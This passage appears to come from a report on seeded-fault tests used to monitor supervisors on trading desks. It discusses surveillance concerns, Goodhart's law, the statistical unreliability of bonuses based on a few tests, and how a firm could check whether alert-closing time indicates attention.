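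Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that a firm may later use the data to judge employees. They also cite Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. For example, if bonuses depend on catching seeded faults, employees have a reason to warn one another when a test begins.

Bonuses based on a handful of tests would also reward luck. Suppose one supervisor misses 10% of faults and another misses 30%, and each takes ten tests. The better supervisor has a 26% chance of missing two or more faults, and the worse one has a 15% chance of missing at most one. Supervisors should still see their own results, but a firm should not rank them on so little evidence.

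Nobody appears to have published data from trading desks on whether any of these indicators predicts missed faults. A firm with a seeded-fault programme can test this itself by comparing how supervisors handled alerts in the hour before faults they caught with how they handled them in the hour before faults they missed. If they closed alerts equally fast in both cases, closing time is a poor measure of their attention, and the firm needs a better indicator.
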